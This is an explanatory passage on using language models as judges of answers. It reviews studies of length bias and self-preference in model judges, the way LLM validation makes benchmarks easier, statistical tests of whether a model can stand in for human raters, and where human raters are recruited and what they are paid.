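Evidence on whether judges still prefer long answers is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict on MT-Bench for any of the 21 judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested favoured longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured concise ones. When the longer answer was more complete, all five models usually chose it, as a good judge should.

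In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which compared long-form answers, GPT-4o disagreed with people in 419 cases. In 248 of these (59%), it chose a long answer when people preferred a concise one. This is a moderate bias towards length, which crowd workers also have.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, found a much stronger association in medicine. Eight current models answered 620 questions from practising physicians, and each model then ranked all eight answers. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places higher. This isn't purely bias, because the judges also scored completeness and some long answers may have deserved to rank higher. Still, a developer who trains a chatbot to rank well with such a judge will probably get longer answers whether or not patients need them.

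#### A judge's own answers

Ansari and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether models favour their own answers. A model that ranks itself first might be right, so they compared its ranking of its own answer with the other seven judges' rankings of the same answer:

self-preference = average rank from the other judges − rank from the answer's own model

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. The gap was largest for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7. For the weakest model, Qwen 3.8 27B, the gap was only 0.32 places.

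The judges did not know who had written each answer, and telling them reduced their preference for their own answers only slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15 on the same questions. Removing the scoring criteria didn't help either. The judges probably respond to a familiar style or way of reasoning, so hiding names doesn't prevent this bias. A physician review was still incomplete, so the study can't show whose rankings were closest to good medicine, but the eight judges can't all be neutral, since each favoured its own answers.

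Ansari and colleagues recommend a panel of language-model judges from different developers. In a panel of eight, one judge with a bias of 1.22 places moves the average by only about 0.15. A panel works less well if the models share a preference, such as for long answers.

#### Losing the human standard

A shared error is hardest to find when people no longer check anything. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) studies grammar tests in which a model must tell an acceptable sentence from a nearly identical unacceptable one. Researchers often have people check the labels on these sentences. As the title states, the tests become easier for language models when a language model does the checking.

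For example, suppose a test has 100 sound questions and models get 20 of them wrong. An LLM checker is likely to have trouble with some of the same questions. If it throws out ten of the 20 as faulty, the models' score rises from 80% to 89% although no model has improved. The same could happen to chatbot ratings if models write the answers, judge them and flag judgments that look unreliable.

### Testing whether a model can replace a rater

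Before relying on a language model judge, a requester can test whether it agrees with a group of human raters about as well as another person would. This is a fairer standard than perfect agreement, because people don't agree perfectly with one another.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this into a procedure that needs at least three human raters and 50 to 100 items. The requester sets aside each rater in turn and checks, for each item, whether that rater or the model agrees better with the remaining raters. The model passes if it does well enough against at least half of the raters, after a correction for running several tests.

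"Well enough" includes an allowance, because models are cheaper than people. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 when the human raters are crowd workers and 0.2 when they are experts. The statistic is:

t = (human's average lead − allowance) / (standard deviation / √number of items)

Suppose a rater matches the others better than the model does on 12 of 100 items, worse on eight, and equally well on 80. The human's lead is 0.04, with a standard deviation of about 0.45. With the allowance for experts, t is −3.6, so the model easily beats this rater. With the allowance for crowd workers, t is −1.3, which isn't significant. A model can therefore pass while being slightly worse than the people it replaces, so the requester should decide in advance how much worse is acceptable.

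At least one of the six models passed with some form of instructions on nine of the ten datasets, and none passed on the tenth, MT-Bench. GPT-4o did at least as well as the held-out expert on 77% of MT-Bench items, but each item had only about two human ratings, so the test may have had too little data to detect a good judge.

The procedure works best when the same people rate every item, which rarely happens with crowds. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human ratings for each item, replaces one with the model's, and recalculates alpha, repeating this many times with different samples of items and ratings. The model passes if the requester can be confident that disagreement has risen by no more than 10%. For example, if people have an alpha of 0.40, their disagreement is 0.60, so the model may lower alpha by at most 0.06.

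Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets, and the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%). Choosing the best instructions for each combination raised the number of passes to 95 (47%), though trying several sets of instructions also gives a model more chances to pass by luck. Results depended heavily on the task, as every model passed on one set of restaurant reviews and none did on a set about persuasion.

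In one image dataset with known correct answers, nine model set-ups were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate set-ups passed. This is good evidence that the test works when people are mostly right, as they were for these images (94%).

However, the test has a serious limit for chatbot ratings. Omar and colleagues recommend using it only when alpha among human raters is at least 0.2, because even a model that answers at random can pass when people hardly agree. Alpha was below 0.2 in most of their datasets of preferences between machine outputs. For such comparisons, a requester needs clearer questions or better raters before learning much from the test.

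Neither test checks whether the human raters are right. If a requester used Wu and Aji's crowd as the standard, either test could pass a model that ignored major factual errors and fail a careful one. Raters who copy a chatbot would also make the model look more human than it is. The comparison group should therefore be people who can do the task unaided, and for factual questions the requester should add answers with planted errors.

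The test items should also resemble the final task. Norman and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, which has objectively correct answers. If the judge will compare its own developer's chatbot with a rival's, the items should include answers from both, or the test won't reveal self-preference.

### Where human raters come from now

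With Mechanical Turk closed, researchers who want ordinary readers mostly have to use managed panels. The judges for CrowdRAG-25 came from Prolific, and Nakamura and colleagues recruited their crowd through CloudResearch Connect. Upwork is better for requesters who want to review each person's experience, as Gienapp and colleagues did with their writers. For translation, WMT used Toloka's selected crowd alongside professional linguists.

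Some organisations have their own raters. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), which tested 54 LLM judges, used an internal "data factory" to collect three ratings for each of 1,994 answers. The data factory trained its annotators and gave them regular feedback. All the annotators were in North America, which may have affected their judgments, according to the study. Published studies contain less information about whom AI companies hire for ratings that they keep private.

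The Prolific judges earned about $13.20 an hour and the Upwork writers $14.40, several times what the median Mechanical Turk worker had earned. But testing an LLM judge doesn't take many ratings. Gienapp and colleagues paid 37 cents per pair for all seven questions. At that rate, three people could each judge 100 pairs for about $110 before fees.
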